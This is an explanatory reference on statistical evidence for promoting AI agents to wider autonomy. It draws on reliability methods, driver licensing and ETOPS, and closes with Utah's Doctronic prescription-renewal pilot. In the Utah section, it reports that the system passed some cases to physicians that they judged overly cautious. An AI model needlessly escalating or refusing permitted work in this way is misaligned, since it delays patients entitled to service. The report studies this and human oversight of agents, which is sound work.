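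A fall in ordinary mistakes may not mean a fall in severe ones. Developers of automated vehicles count "disengagements", in which control passes to a human driver, and people have often treated the rate as a sign of progress. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that forecasts of this rate are useful for planning but should not directly support a safety claim. The correction rate in the Digital Apprentice scheme is a similar measure. If it falls from 7% to 3%, the agent's work needs less editing, but the risk of a disastrous action could be unchanged.

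Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release, and suggest adding simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and limited pilot programs. Someone then has to combine these different kinds of evidence.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

The zero-failure bound doesn't account for anything known about an agent before its record begins. A company has usually tested the agent and built safeguards around it by then, so it has reasons to expect good performance.

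Bayesian inference can include those reasons. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. 95% confidence then means a 95% probability that the agent is within the limit, given the prior and the record, whereas under the zero-failure method it means that an agent above the limit would produce such a clean record at most 5% of the time.

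A full prior requires a probability for every failure rate, and nobody has evidence for that much detail. When the record contains few or no failures, the details the assessor invents can determine the answer. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support. The method then uses the least favourable of all the priors that fit those beliefs.

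In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to vehicles, the main belief has the form "I am θ confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε". Suppose the shop is 90% confident that the refund agent fails at most once in 10,000 refunds, and it wants to show that the failure rate is below 1%. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 10,000, the worst rate that the belief allows. It puts the other 10% barely above 1%, because a much worse agent would probably have failed already. After n clean refunds, the confidence that the failure rate is below p is at least

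θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

With these figures, the shop's confidence reaches 95% after 76 clean refunds, compared with 299 under the zero-failure method. If the shop is only 10% confident at the start, it needs 517 clean refunds. If it starts at 50%, it needs 296, almost the same as under the zero-failure method.

The effect is the same for vehicles. Zhao and colleagues set ε at a hundredth of the human death rate and calculate how many miles without a death would show that the vehicles are as safe as human drivers. They get 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence and 476 million with 10%, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

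So the required record can shrink by a factor of four, but only if someone can justify the 90%. For vehicles, Zhao and colleagues suggest relying partly on simple safety systems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify conventionally. The shop has an equivalent if its payment software blocks any refund above $100, whatever the agent requests. That limit supports a strong belief that the agent won't pay out $5,000 at once, but not that it will refund the right customer. Even careful assessments can be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

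The method has two limitations for deciding promotions. First, no number of clean runs can support a failure rate below ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates. Second, a single failure greatly increases the evidence needed. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an assessor wants to show a death rate below 4.12 per billion miles after one death. This takes 1.15 billion miles if the assessor initially considers every rate equally likely, but 3.88 billion with the conservative method, even with 90% prior confidence. After a failure, the least favourable prior places that 90% at an extremely low rate, where even one death would be almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against the belief that the vehicle is safe.

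### Confidence bootstrapping

A company deciding on a promotion may only need to know whether the agent can work for the next month without causing harm, not the agent's failure rate. This is a weaker claim, so a modest record can support it.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this into a rule for expanding a fleet of automated vehicles. A little safe operation justifies a limited amount of further operation, and if that is also safe, it justifies more. The paper calls the amount of further operation justified at any time the *confidence horizon*.

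The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap, their term for a harmful failure. If it does have such a fault, it fails with an unknown probability q on each run. After T runs without a mishap, the probability of getting through another kT runs is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + kT)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

The conservative method uses whichever q makes this smallest. Take P = 90%, T = 100 and k = 5. The least favourable q is about 0.37%, or one failure in 270 runs. A much more frequent fault would probably have appeared in the first 100 runs, and a much rarer one would probably not appear in the next 500. With this q, a hundred clean runs give 94% confidence that the next 500 will also be clean. Under the zero-failure method, the same record can only show that the failure rate is below 3%.

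Most of that confidence comes from the prior. To be 95% confident of avoiding a mishap over as many future runs as have already been clean, the assessor must start with P at 82%. For five times as many runs, P must be 92%, and for a hundred times as many, about 95%, the same as the target confidence.

Bishop and colleagues give the example of a small fleet of test cars on public roads. The cars are too complex for anyone to claim they have no faults, so the assessor starts with 80% confidence that they cause at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. Each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, so over the first 100 vehicle-months that rate adds only about a 1% chance of an accident, and the calculation can treat the rate as zero. The assessor wants at least a 90% chance of no mishap, and with P at 80% the horizon is three times as long as past operation (k = 3).

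1. One car drives for a month without a mishap. The horizon is three vehicle-months, so three cars may drive for the next month.
2. After that month the record stands at four vehicle-months, and the horizon is 12. The operator expands to nine cars, which use nine of the 12.
3. After the third month the record is 13 vehicle-months, and the horizon is 39. If the fleet stays at nine cars, it can drive for another 39/9 = 4.3 months.

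The first month is the weak point because there is no past operation, so the horizon is zero. The only support for driving the first car is the 80% belief, which is less than the 90% required afterwards. A regulator would have to accept that initial risk or demand better evidence before the car leaves the test track.

Expansion also uses up the horizon faster. In another example, five vehicles operate for 24 months at a restricted site, such as a factory or mine, giving 120 vehicle-months and a horizon of 600 vehicle-months (k = 5). Five vehicles would take ten years to use up that horizon, but if the operator adds ten vehicles a month, it lasts about ten months. Bishop and colleagues find that adding three a month for the first year, and then ten, keeps the horizon from falling below 15.4 months.

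The shop could use the same method. If it has 80% prior confidence that the refund agent has no serious fault, wants a 90% chance of avoiding a serious failure, and has seen 500 refunds without one, it can let the agent handle 1,500 more before reviewing the decision. Those refunds would take 37 days at 40 a day, but less than four days if the company extends the agent to ten shops of the same size, so a review date fixed in weeks could come too late.

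However, the method only covers more work of the same kind, and promotion often changes the kind of work. Bishop and colleagues require future runs to resemble past ones in everything that affects the chance of a mishap. They give the example that summer driving is poor evidence about winter driving. When a promotion removes human approval, a cautious shop would therefore restart its count of clean runs at zero, begin with a few unsupervised refunds a day, and use the horizon to decide when to increase the volume.

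The failure rate must also stay the same, so a model upgrade interrupts the calculation. Any mishap ends it, because if P is the probability that the system has no fault, a mishap caused by the system proves that it has one. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when an accident would be alarming anyway, but they consider the method inadequate once a large fleet has driven so far that even safe vehicles would have had accidents.

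### Runs that are not independent

All the calculations so far treat each run as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures tend to cluster. Difficult inputs can arrive together, the first failure can corrupt the program's internal state, and conditions can become steadily harder. The refund agent would face a cluster of difficult inputs if a courier lost a van of parcels and 60 unusual claims arrived in an afternoon.

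Their model adds one number to the failure rate p, the probability λ that a failure immediately follows another. If λ equals p, the runs are independent. The probability of n clean runs is

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p)]^(n − 1)

Suppose the agent fails 1% of the time overall and λ is 0.9, so its failures come in bursts of ten on average. It then has a 73% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, compared with 5% if the runs were independent. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 2,950 runs, roughly ten times as many as with independent runs. If λ is 1, either every run fails or every run succeeds, so the chance of a clean record is 99% however long it is.

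An assessor who only suspects such dependence cannot always remove the doubt by collecting more clean runs. In one example, Salako and Zhao assume 75% prior confidence that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and ask whether the record supports the weaker claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. As clean runs accumulate, confidence in the weaker claim first rises and then falls. Even a system that fails once in 100,000 demands should eventually fail, so a long enough clean record becomes evidence that the runs are succeeding together for some reason unrelated to reliability. The test cases may be too easy, for instance, or the checker may be missing failures.

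If the system might have no faults at all, confidence does not fall, but it levels off at about

θ / (θ + φ)

where θ is the prior probability that the system has no faults and φ is the prior probability that the runs are positively correlated. With θ at 70% and φ at 10%, confidence can never exceed 87.5%. To reach 95%, the assessor must start with φ below about 4%. A few isolated failures can help here, since they show that runs don't all succeed or fail together. Salako and Zhao find cases in which a record with some failures eventually supports more confidence than a clean one, although each failure also adds to the testing required.

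Using copies of the same model does not by itself make their runs statistically dependent. If ten copies of the refund agent handle ten unrelated sets of claims, they provide as much evidence about their common failure rate as one copy that handles all the claims. The runs become dependent when the copies receive similar inputs, share a memory, or use the same faulty tool. Suppose 300 refunds fall into 30 groups of ten near-identical claims, and each group succeeds or fails together. The shop then has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of 1%.

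Evaluators can allow for this by counting groups of related runs instead of individual runs. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of safety risks in workplace agents, derives its test cases from 76 source tasks and runs them under several configurations. It calculates 95% intervals by repeatedly drawing 76 source tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keeping all the cases from each chosen task together. This resampling method is called a bootstrap, but it is unrelated to confidence bootstrapping. A shop could group refunds by courier incident or type of claim in the same way, if its log records those details.

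The log also needs to record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study safety monitors that can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. They find that a log which only counts failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. The refund agent can also fail in two ways, by paying a claim it should refuse or refusing one it should pay. Four errors in 1,000 refunds could be four annoyed customers or four payments to fraudsters, and those payments become much harder to reverse once a promotion removes human approval.

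## What does a waiting period add, and how long should it be?

A count of clean runs is the same whether the agent completes 2,995 refunds in an afternoon or over ten weeks, but some problems can show up over ten weeks that wouldn't in an afternoon.

Some errors surface late. If the refund agent refuses a valid claim, the customer may dispute the original payment with their bank, and the shop may not hear about it for weeks. If the agent pays a false claim for a lost parcel, the shop may find out only when the courier finishes its enquiry. If the log shows no errors on the day after the last refund, the agent may have made none, or it may have made some that nobody has found yet.

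Some conditions occur only once a month or once a year. An agent that built its record between March and May has never handled the surge in returns after Christmas. Claims also change in ways that don't repeat, such as when the shop switches courier or fraudsters work out which stories the agent accepts. Refunds from one afternoon cover only that day's claims, but with ten weeks of refunds the shop can compare the error rate in the first two weeks with the rate in the last two.

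Reviewers need time as well. At three minutes a case, one person takes 150 hours to read 2,995 refunds, which is nearly four working weeks. Reading the cases as they come in adds little to the wait, but if the reviewer starts only on the last day, the shop has to extend the wait or promote the agent on a record nobody has read.

### The case against waiting

Time alone provides none of these benefits. Under the Agentic Trust Framework, an agent that handles only three claims in eight weeks has still completed the longest waiting period. The shop has learned almost nothing about the agent, and the agent is no different unless someone has changed its model, instructions or tools.

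A very busy agent has the opposite problem. At 5,000 refunds a day, it completes 2,995 in about 14 hours. If every error appeared immediately and every day's claims looked alike, another eight weeks would teach the shop little, and employees would spend those weeks on checks the agent may not need.

The value of a waiting period depends on how much work the agent does, how quickly its errors become apparent, and how much conditions vary over time.

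### A rule built from three times

The following rule is this reference's own reasoning, not a published standard. The waiting period W should satisfy

W ≥ max(N / v, D, C)

where N is the number of tasks the shop needs to see, v is the number of tasks the agent completes each day, D is the delay before errors come to light, and C is the length of the cycle that matters for the work. If W is shorter than N / v, the agent hasn't done enough tasks. If it is shorter than D, errors in even the first task may still be hidden. If it is shorter than C, the record leaves out part of the cycle.

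Suppose the refund agent already issues small refunds alone, and the shop wants evidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong before it raises the limit. Under the zero-failure bound, the shop needs 2,995 refunds without an error, which takes 75 days at 40 a day. The Agentic Trust Framework's longest wait, eight weeks, allows only 2,240 refunds. Even if all of them are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.13%, slightly above the shop's 0.1% target.

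If disputed payments can take up to 90 days to reach the shop and the relevant cycle is a month (both figures are illustrative), the dispute delay is the longest of the three times, and the minimum wait rises from 75 days to 90.

Even 90 days is only a minimum, because on day 90 only the refunds from the first day have had the full 90 days to be disputed. If the shop wants to count only refunds that have had the full 90 days, it must add that delay to the longer of the other two times, which gives 75 + 90 = 165 days.

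The table applies both versions to shops of different sizes.

| Refunds a day | Time for 2,995 refunds | Dispute delay | Cycle | Minimum wait | Wait until every counted refund has settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 599 days | 90 days | 30 days | 599 days | 689 days |
| 40 | 75 days | 90 days | 30 days | 90 days | 165 days |
| 5,000 | 14 hours | 90 days | 30 days | 90 days | 120 days |

At five refunds a day, exposure requires a wait of 599 days. This is impractical because the shop will probably replace the model before then and have to start again. It could instead settle for evidence that fewer than 1% of refunds are wrong, which takes 299 refunds, or 60 days. The dispute delay is then the longest time, so the minimum wait is 90 days. At 5,000 refunds a day, the wait depends almost entirely on the dispute delay and the cycle.

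The shop can shorten the full wait if it knows how disputes spread over time. If they arrive evenly over the 90 days, half will have arrived by day 45, so a 45-day-old refund counts as half a settled one. The 2,240 refunds from eight weeks' work then count as only about 700 settled ones, and the upper bound is 0.43% instead of 0.13%. At 40 refunds a day, the agent reaches the equivalent of 2,995 settled refunds after 120 days, the original 75 plus the average delay of 45.

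At 5,000 refunds a day, the agent reaches the required number in 11 days, well before the 90-day floor. A busy shop would have a good argument that the rule is too strict only if serious errors surface as early as ordinary ones. In that case, with so many refunds, a high error rate would produce some disputes early. But if the shop discovers a certain kind of fraud only in a quarterly audit, 11 days without disputes are no evidence of how well the agent handles that fraud, however many refunds it has processed.

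The choice of cycle can matter even more. If the shop requires the agent to work through a Christmas season first, C is a year and the minimum wait at 40 refunds a day rises from 90 days to 365. Two older systems, for learner drivers and for aircraft, have had to set waiting periods under similar pressures.

### Learner drivers

Graduated driver licensing gives new drivers their permissions in stages. *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (Masten, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) describes the three stages usual in the United States. In the first, a learner may drive only with a licensed adult, for a minimum holding period. In the second, the driver may drive alone, but with limits on night driving and teenage passengers. The third is a full licence. Some states also use "contingent advancement", requiring drivers to stay free of crashes and convictions to move up.

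The American evaluations cover holding periods from three months to a year. Northern Ireland chose six months for car drivers, and the Department for Infrastructure's *Green light for Graduated Driver Licensing from October* (2026) gives 1 October 2026 as the scheme's planned start date. Under the scheme, learners must also complete a logbook, and restrictions on new drivers last for 24 months instead of 12. The UK government has been consulting on its own minimum learning period. The Department for Transport's *Reminder* (2026) lists three and six months as the options, and the department's *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers (category B driving licence)* (2026) states no preference.

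Graduated driver licensing schemes as a whole seem to reduce crashes. Cochrane's *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, a review by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, covers 34 studies that compared crashes before and after a scheme began, or in places with and without one. The schemes differed too much for the reviewers to pool the results. Among 16-year-olds, crashes per head of population fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year, with a range of 8% to 27% across five studies. Injury crashes fell by a median of 21%, with a range of 2% to 46%.

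Masten and colleagues pooled results from 14 studies published since 2001 and found 16% fewer crashes among 16-year-olds and 11% fewer among 17-year-olds, but no reliable change at 18 or 19. These comparisons are observational, so other changes in law or traffic may account for part of the drop.

The effect of the waiting period is much harder to determine. NHTSA's *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (2015), a summary of the same work by the US road-safety agency, reports 12% fewer crashes among 16-year-olds under schemes with a six-month holding period and 40% fewer under schemes with a 12-month one. These figures describe whole schemes, and a state with a long holding period may also have stricter rules on passengers or night driving, so the difference may not be due to the longer wait. The analysis also looked at studies of the holding period by itself and found no reliable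 effect for any period up to six months. It had too few studies to settle the matter, and this comparison didn't include 12-month periods.

*Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* (McCartt, Teoh and colleagues, 2010) used a larger dataset, with quarterly counts of drivers in fatal crashes across the United States from 1996 to 2007. It used the rate for drivers aged 30 to 59 to control for other influences in each state and period. States whose laws rated "good" had 30% fewer fatal crashes per 100,000 teenagers aged 15 to 17 than states whose laws rated "poor". A longer holding period made no difference once the researchers accounted for teenagers being older when they could first drive alone. Requiring more hours of practice had no independent association with fatal crashes either.

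Later licensing, by contrast, was associated with a lower fatal crash rate. Masten and colleagues report from the same study that the rate was 7% lower with a six-month delay in licensing and 13% lower with a one-year delay. A ban on teenage passengers was associated with a 21% lower rate. Night driving restrictions were associated with a 20% lower rate when they began at 8 pm, but only a 9% lower rate when they began at 1 am.

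Part of the benefit of delay may come from less driving. These rates count crashes per teenager, including teenagers who don't drive. Someone who gets a permit at 16 and must hold it for a year can't drive alone until 17, so crashes among 16-year-olds could fall even if they learned nothing during that year.

Contingent advancement is closer to a promotion based on a record. NHTSA found 21% fewer crashes among 16-year-olds and 15% fewer among 17-year-olds under schemes that included it, but these figures also describe whole schemes. In its current guide, NHTSA gives the learner's permit, the night restrictions and the passenger restrictions the same five-star rating for effectiveness, which does little to separate the components.

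### Twin-engine aircraft

Aviation regulators faced a similar question about twin-engine airliners, which can fly on one engine but must then reach an airport before the other fails. From 1953, US rules kept these planes within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at their single-engine speed. *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how the agency began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, under rules known as ETOPS. *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), a final rule published in the Federal Register, later put the requirements into regulation.

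ETOPS requires two approvals. The manufacturer needs one for the combination of aircraft and engine, and the airline needs another for its own operation.

Manufacturers traditionally earn approval through service experience. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the part of the regulations on aircraft design, requires the combination of airplane and engine to have flown at least 250,000 engine-hours across all airlines worldwide. Its average rate of in-flight engine shutdowns over the latest 12 months must also be low enough for the diversion time the manufacturer wants. CustomsMobile, which republishes US regulations, showed the same service requirement on 2 September 2026.

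The airline's traditional route is time served. The table sets the two requirements side by side.

| Longest diversion | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's service time |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 or fewer | 12 consecutive months with the aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 or fewer | 12 consecutive months of 120-minute operations |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 or fewer | 180-minute authority and satisfactory experience, with no set number of months |
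| Beyond 240 minutes | 0.01 or fewer | 24 consecutive months at 180 minutes or more, at least 12 of them at 240 |

An aircraft with a shutdown rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can still qualify for 120 minutes, but the manufacturer must list corrective actions that would lower the rate to 0.02.

The permitted engine shutdown rate falls faster than the diversion time grows. If the two engines fail independently, the chance that the second shuts down during a diversion is about 10 in 100,000 for two hours at 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, about 6 in 100,000 for three hours at 0.02, and about 4 in 100,000 for four hours at 0.01. Each wider permission therefore carries a lower risk per diversion, whereas several of the AI schemes raise their pass marks without linking them to what the new permission puts at risk.

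The 250,000 hours are also roughly enough to test these rates. With no shutdowns in that time, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.012 per 1,000 hours, which is below the limit for 180 minutes and just above the limit for longer diversions. A record that only just meets the 180-minute limit is less convincing, because five shutdowns in 250,000 hours give an observed rate of 0.02, but the true rate could be as high as 0.042.

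The airline's 12 months have a weaker basis. The FAA explains that it relied on service experience in 1985 because airlines wanted approval for aircraft they were already flying, but it gives no calculation for the 12 months. It can shorten the period for an airline with long experience of a related engine, or lengthen it if the aircraft have made unusually few takeoffs or haven't yet been through heavy maintenance. The two reasons for lengthening it match two parts of the three-part rule, since few takeoffs mean too little exposure and no heavy maintenance means an incomplete cycle.

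The FAA also allows time for review. An airline that relies on service experience should apply at least 60 days before it wants to start.

### When tests replaced service time

A new aircraft has no service record, so a rule based only on experience would keep it off long routes for its first years. The FAA therefore accepts other evidence. Under the "Early ETOPS" method, the manufacturer has to:

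- show how the new design prevents relevant problems that occurred on its earlier aircraft
- design the engine installation to prevent shutdowns, and if it relies on analysis to show this, aim for rates of 0.02 or 0.01 per 1,000 hours
- run the installed engine through a validation test, then take it apart completely and inspect it
- test any auxiliary power unit that the aircraft needs for ETOPS for 3,000 operating cycles
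- fly diversions of the maximum length, including some on one engine and some with other serious failures
- report, track and resolve the problems that come up along the way

A combined method requires 15,000 engine-hours of service, 6% of the usual total. That service replaces the long flight demonstration, but the other Early ETOPS requirements still apply, along with the shorter flight test from the service method.

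Airlines can also take an accelerated route to approvals of up to 180 minutes. Instead of waiting 12 or 24 months, the airline shows that its maintenance, training and flight planning work as intended. It can do this on paper or with another type of aircraft, and it finishes with validation flights that the FAA observes. It should apply six months ahead, and reviews normally continue until at least six months after the new flights begin. The FAA says most approvals since it introduced this route have used it.

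However, the accelerated route for twin-engine planes stops at 180 minutes, and an airline that wants to go beyond 240 minutes must still complete its 24 months. The FAA therefore accepts tests in place of experience at the lower levels, but it grants the highest level only to airlines with experience at the one just below.

Measurement continues after approval. The regulation on fleets already in service uses the same shutdown rates of 0.02 for approvals up to 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that, with a partial exception for the North Pacific (reproduced in a 2024 training sheet from ARSA, the trade association for aircraft repair stations).

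### What transfers to AI agents

A learner driver gets older and gains practice during a holding period, but a fixed model does neither. The clearest finding about delay in the driving research, that later licensing is associated with fewer fatal crashes, is therefore the least relevant to an AI agent. Some agents do improve because people revise their instructions after each correction. For those agents, the error rate since the latest revision is more informative than the number of weeks served.

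The restrictions on dangerous conditions are more useful as a model. New drivers can drive alone by day before they can drive alone late at night. Likewise, the refund agent could work alone for most of the year while an employee approves its decisions during the Christmas returns. Once the agent has handled one season well under supervision, the shop can lift that restriction. That way, the agent doesn't have to wait 365 days for permissions that don't depend on the yearly cycle.

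The driving studies also show why the choice of measure matters. An agent that waits at a low tier will cause fewer incidents per month because it does less on its own. To find out whether a waiting period leads to better promotions, a company would have to compare incidents per unsupervised task after promotion.

Aircraft are a closer comparison in one respect, since neither an engine design nor a model matures with age. The FAA counts engine-hours to learn about the machine, and it wants the airline to complete its months of service partly so that the staff become familiar with maintaining and operating the machine. The shop's employees may also need time to learn how the refund agent fails and how to reverse its mistakes. That is a reason to wait even if the model never changes, but it applies less to a shop that has run a similar agent for years. Such a shop could show that its checks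 work, much as an airline does on the accelerated route.

Businesses that use AI agents could also pool their evidence. Twenty small shops that each handle five refunds a day would need 599 days to collect 2,995 refunds separately but only 30 days together. Pooling would work only if the shops used the same model, instructions and tools on similar claims. Each shop would still need to show that its own staff and payment controls were ready, as each airline does.

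Errors are harder to count for agents than for engines. A crew knows at once when an engine shuts down, so an airline's log is nearly complete on the day of the flight. The shop may not hear about a wrong refund for months, so the three-part rule includes detection delay, which hardly affects a shutdown rate.

Tests are also a weaker substitute for service time with AI agents than with engines. Engineers can take an engine apart after a test and look for wear before it causes a failure, but they have no comparably reliable way to inspect a language model for kinds of claims it will handle badly. Tests can still shorten the refund agent's wait, for instance if the shop replays last January's claims and compares the agent's decisions with the known outcomes. But replayed claims can't include a fraud that someone invents after seeing how the agent responds. The shop can only discover that kind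 of fraud by letting the agent work with real customers under a low limit.

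## What have governments required before an AI system may act alone?

Utah and California both require AI systems to work under human supervision before they act alone. Utah does this through agreements with individual health companies, and California through permits for automated vehicles. Both states measure the supervised period by work completed rather than time, and an agency must approve the move to the next phase. Singapore has published voluntary guidance that recommends gradual expansion but lets each organisation set the numbers.

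### How Utah's prescription pilot works

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system from Doctronic, a company with an online health assistant, would renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) calls it the country's first state-approved program of this kind.

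A patient confirms their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a service that holds prescription records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. Finally, it either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal to one.

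Utah normally reserves these decisions for licensed professionals. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree with a regulator to set particular rules aside for one company for a limited time. Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it in October 2025, for 12 months. It has three phases:

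1. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every decision before a renewal goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals to the pharmacy itself, and physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The first phase resembles the Junior level of the Agentic Trust Framework, and the other two resemble its Senior level. The numbers come from Doctronic's own proposal, which forms part of the agreement and gives no reason for them. The company must measure how often physicians agree with the system, but the agreement doesn't set a minimum rate.

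### 250 patients, or 250 prescriptions for each type of drug?

Fortune (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category during the first phase of Utah's program, but Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the figure as the first 250 patients.

The signed agreement supports the Stanford version, but the state later changed the rule. The pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each medication group advances separately after its own 250, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office doesn't say when it made the change.

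The new rule requires much more evidence. The agreement's list of about 190 drugs covers at least nine classes, including cardiovascular drugs, anticoagulants and mental health drugs. If those classes are the medication groups, physicians must review at least 2,250 prescriptions, 250 per class, before the whole list can advance. Under the old rule, 250 patients spread evenly over nine classes would have been about 28 per class. Even if all 28 renewals in a class were safe, the 95% upper bound on its rate of unsafe renewals would be about 10%. With 250 renewals, all safe, the bound would be 1.2%.

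Accounts of the second phase also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample in phase two, and Fortune also gives 10% for the period after the first 250. But the agreement requires review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients. The state's list of changes to the contract doesn't alter that requirement, so the 10% figure applies to phase three, where it is the top of the range.

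If physicians review every decision, they have a chance to catch each unsafe renewal soon after it goes out. If they review only a 5–10% sample, the system would make an average of 10 to 20 unsafe renewals before physicians reviewed one.

### Seven months in phase one

Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase one after seven months. The agreement contains no waiting period, and the office describes its policy for clinical pilots as moving "on evidence, not on schedule". To advance, the system needed enough reviewed cases, good results and the office's approval.

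The delay is surprising because Doctronic's founders had told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. At 20,000 patients a year and one prescription each, the first 250 prescriptions would take less than five days, and 2,250 would take about six weeks. Either far fewer people used the system than the founders suggested, the office was not yet satisfied, or both.

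The pilot agreement also expires after 12 months, so every month spent in phase one leaves less time for the later phases. This gives a company that wants to show its system can work alone a reason to hurry. The office can grant up to two 12-month extensions, but it must decide on each one. Doctronic's original term ended in October 2026.

### The first five months

The state published results from the first five months in a data sheet in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time. TechTarget explains that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed those cases. The first or second physician supported 97% of the renewals the system had recommended.

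When the system passed a case on, physicians agreed that it needed their attention 69% of the time and considered the other 31% overly cautious. Out of 1,000 requests, these percentages give:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommends renewal | 720 |
| First physician agrees | 655 |
| Only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| Neither physician agrees | 22 |
| System passes the case to a physician | 280 |
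| Physician agrees that the case needed review | 193 |
| Physician considers this overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks because second physicians reviewed only the cases the first had doubted, so they could change a disagreement to an agreement but never the reverse. If they had also reviewed the approved cases and objected to 6% of them, both physicians would have supported only about 86% of the recommended renewals.

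Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This is a better comparison than a bare percentage, since doctors don't always agree on a renewal. However, the physicians judged each renewal on information the system had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, they might not have known that anything was missing.

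The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare notes this limitation and the small sample, and reports that the state has started an independent review. Stanford Law School wrote in its March summary that there were no plans for one.

About three months into the Doctronic pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible weaknesses, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Physicians were authorising every renewal during this period, so the pilot had not tested what happens when nobody checks the system's recommendations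 first.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing the overly cautious decisions. This might save patients an unnecessary wait in 87 of every 1,000 requests, but it could also let through some of the 193 that did need a physician. The state considers overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome", according to the data sheet quoted by TechTarget.

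### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the program. The 11 of its 14 members who signed said the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that refills are not routine, because each one requires a clinical decision about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without that decision, a patient who keeps refilling can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

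The state refused the next day. The heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill, so the program already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the system had to show consistent safety in phase one before moving on, and that the board's role was advisory.

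The reply answers the board's concern about immediate danger, but only for phase one. From phase two onward, a patient could collect a medicine before any physician had reviewed the decision. The state's case depends on how well the phase-one results predict the system's performance without that check. The letter calls the required evidence "consistent safety" but gives no number that the board could test.

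The dispute changed the process. The board has since set up an AI working group, which meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals before approval. The state has also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, butalbital (an ingredient in a headache medicine) and flecainide (a heart-rhythm drug).

### From refills to first prescriptions

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who is on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, has warned of scope creep, in which a system approved for one narrow task gradually takes on others. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that they hoped to move on to new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics, and told Fierce Healthcare that they would like to add diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, the class that includes the newer weight-loss injections.

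The agreement limits Doctronic to the tasks and drugs it lists, which works like an authority ceiling. But the office's director can raise that ceiling by approving a change to the proposal in writing, after consulting the licensing division.

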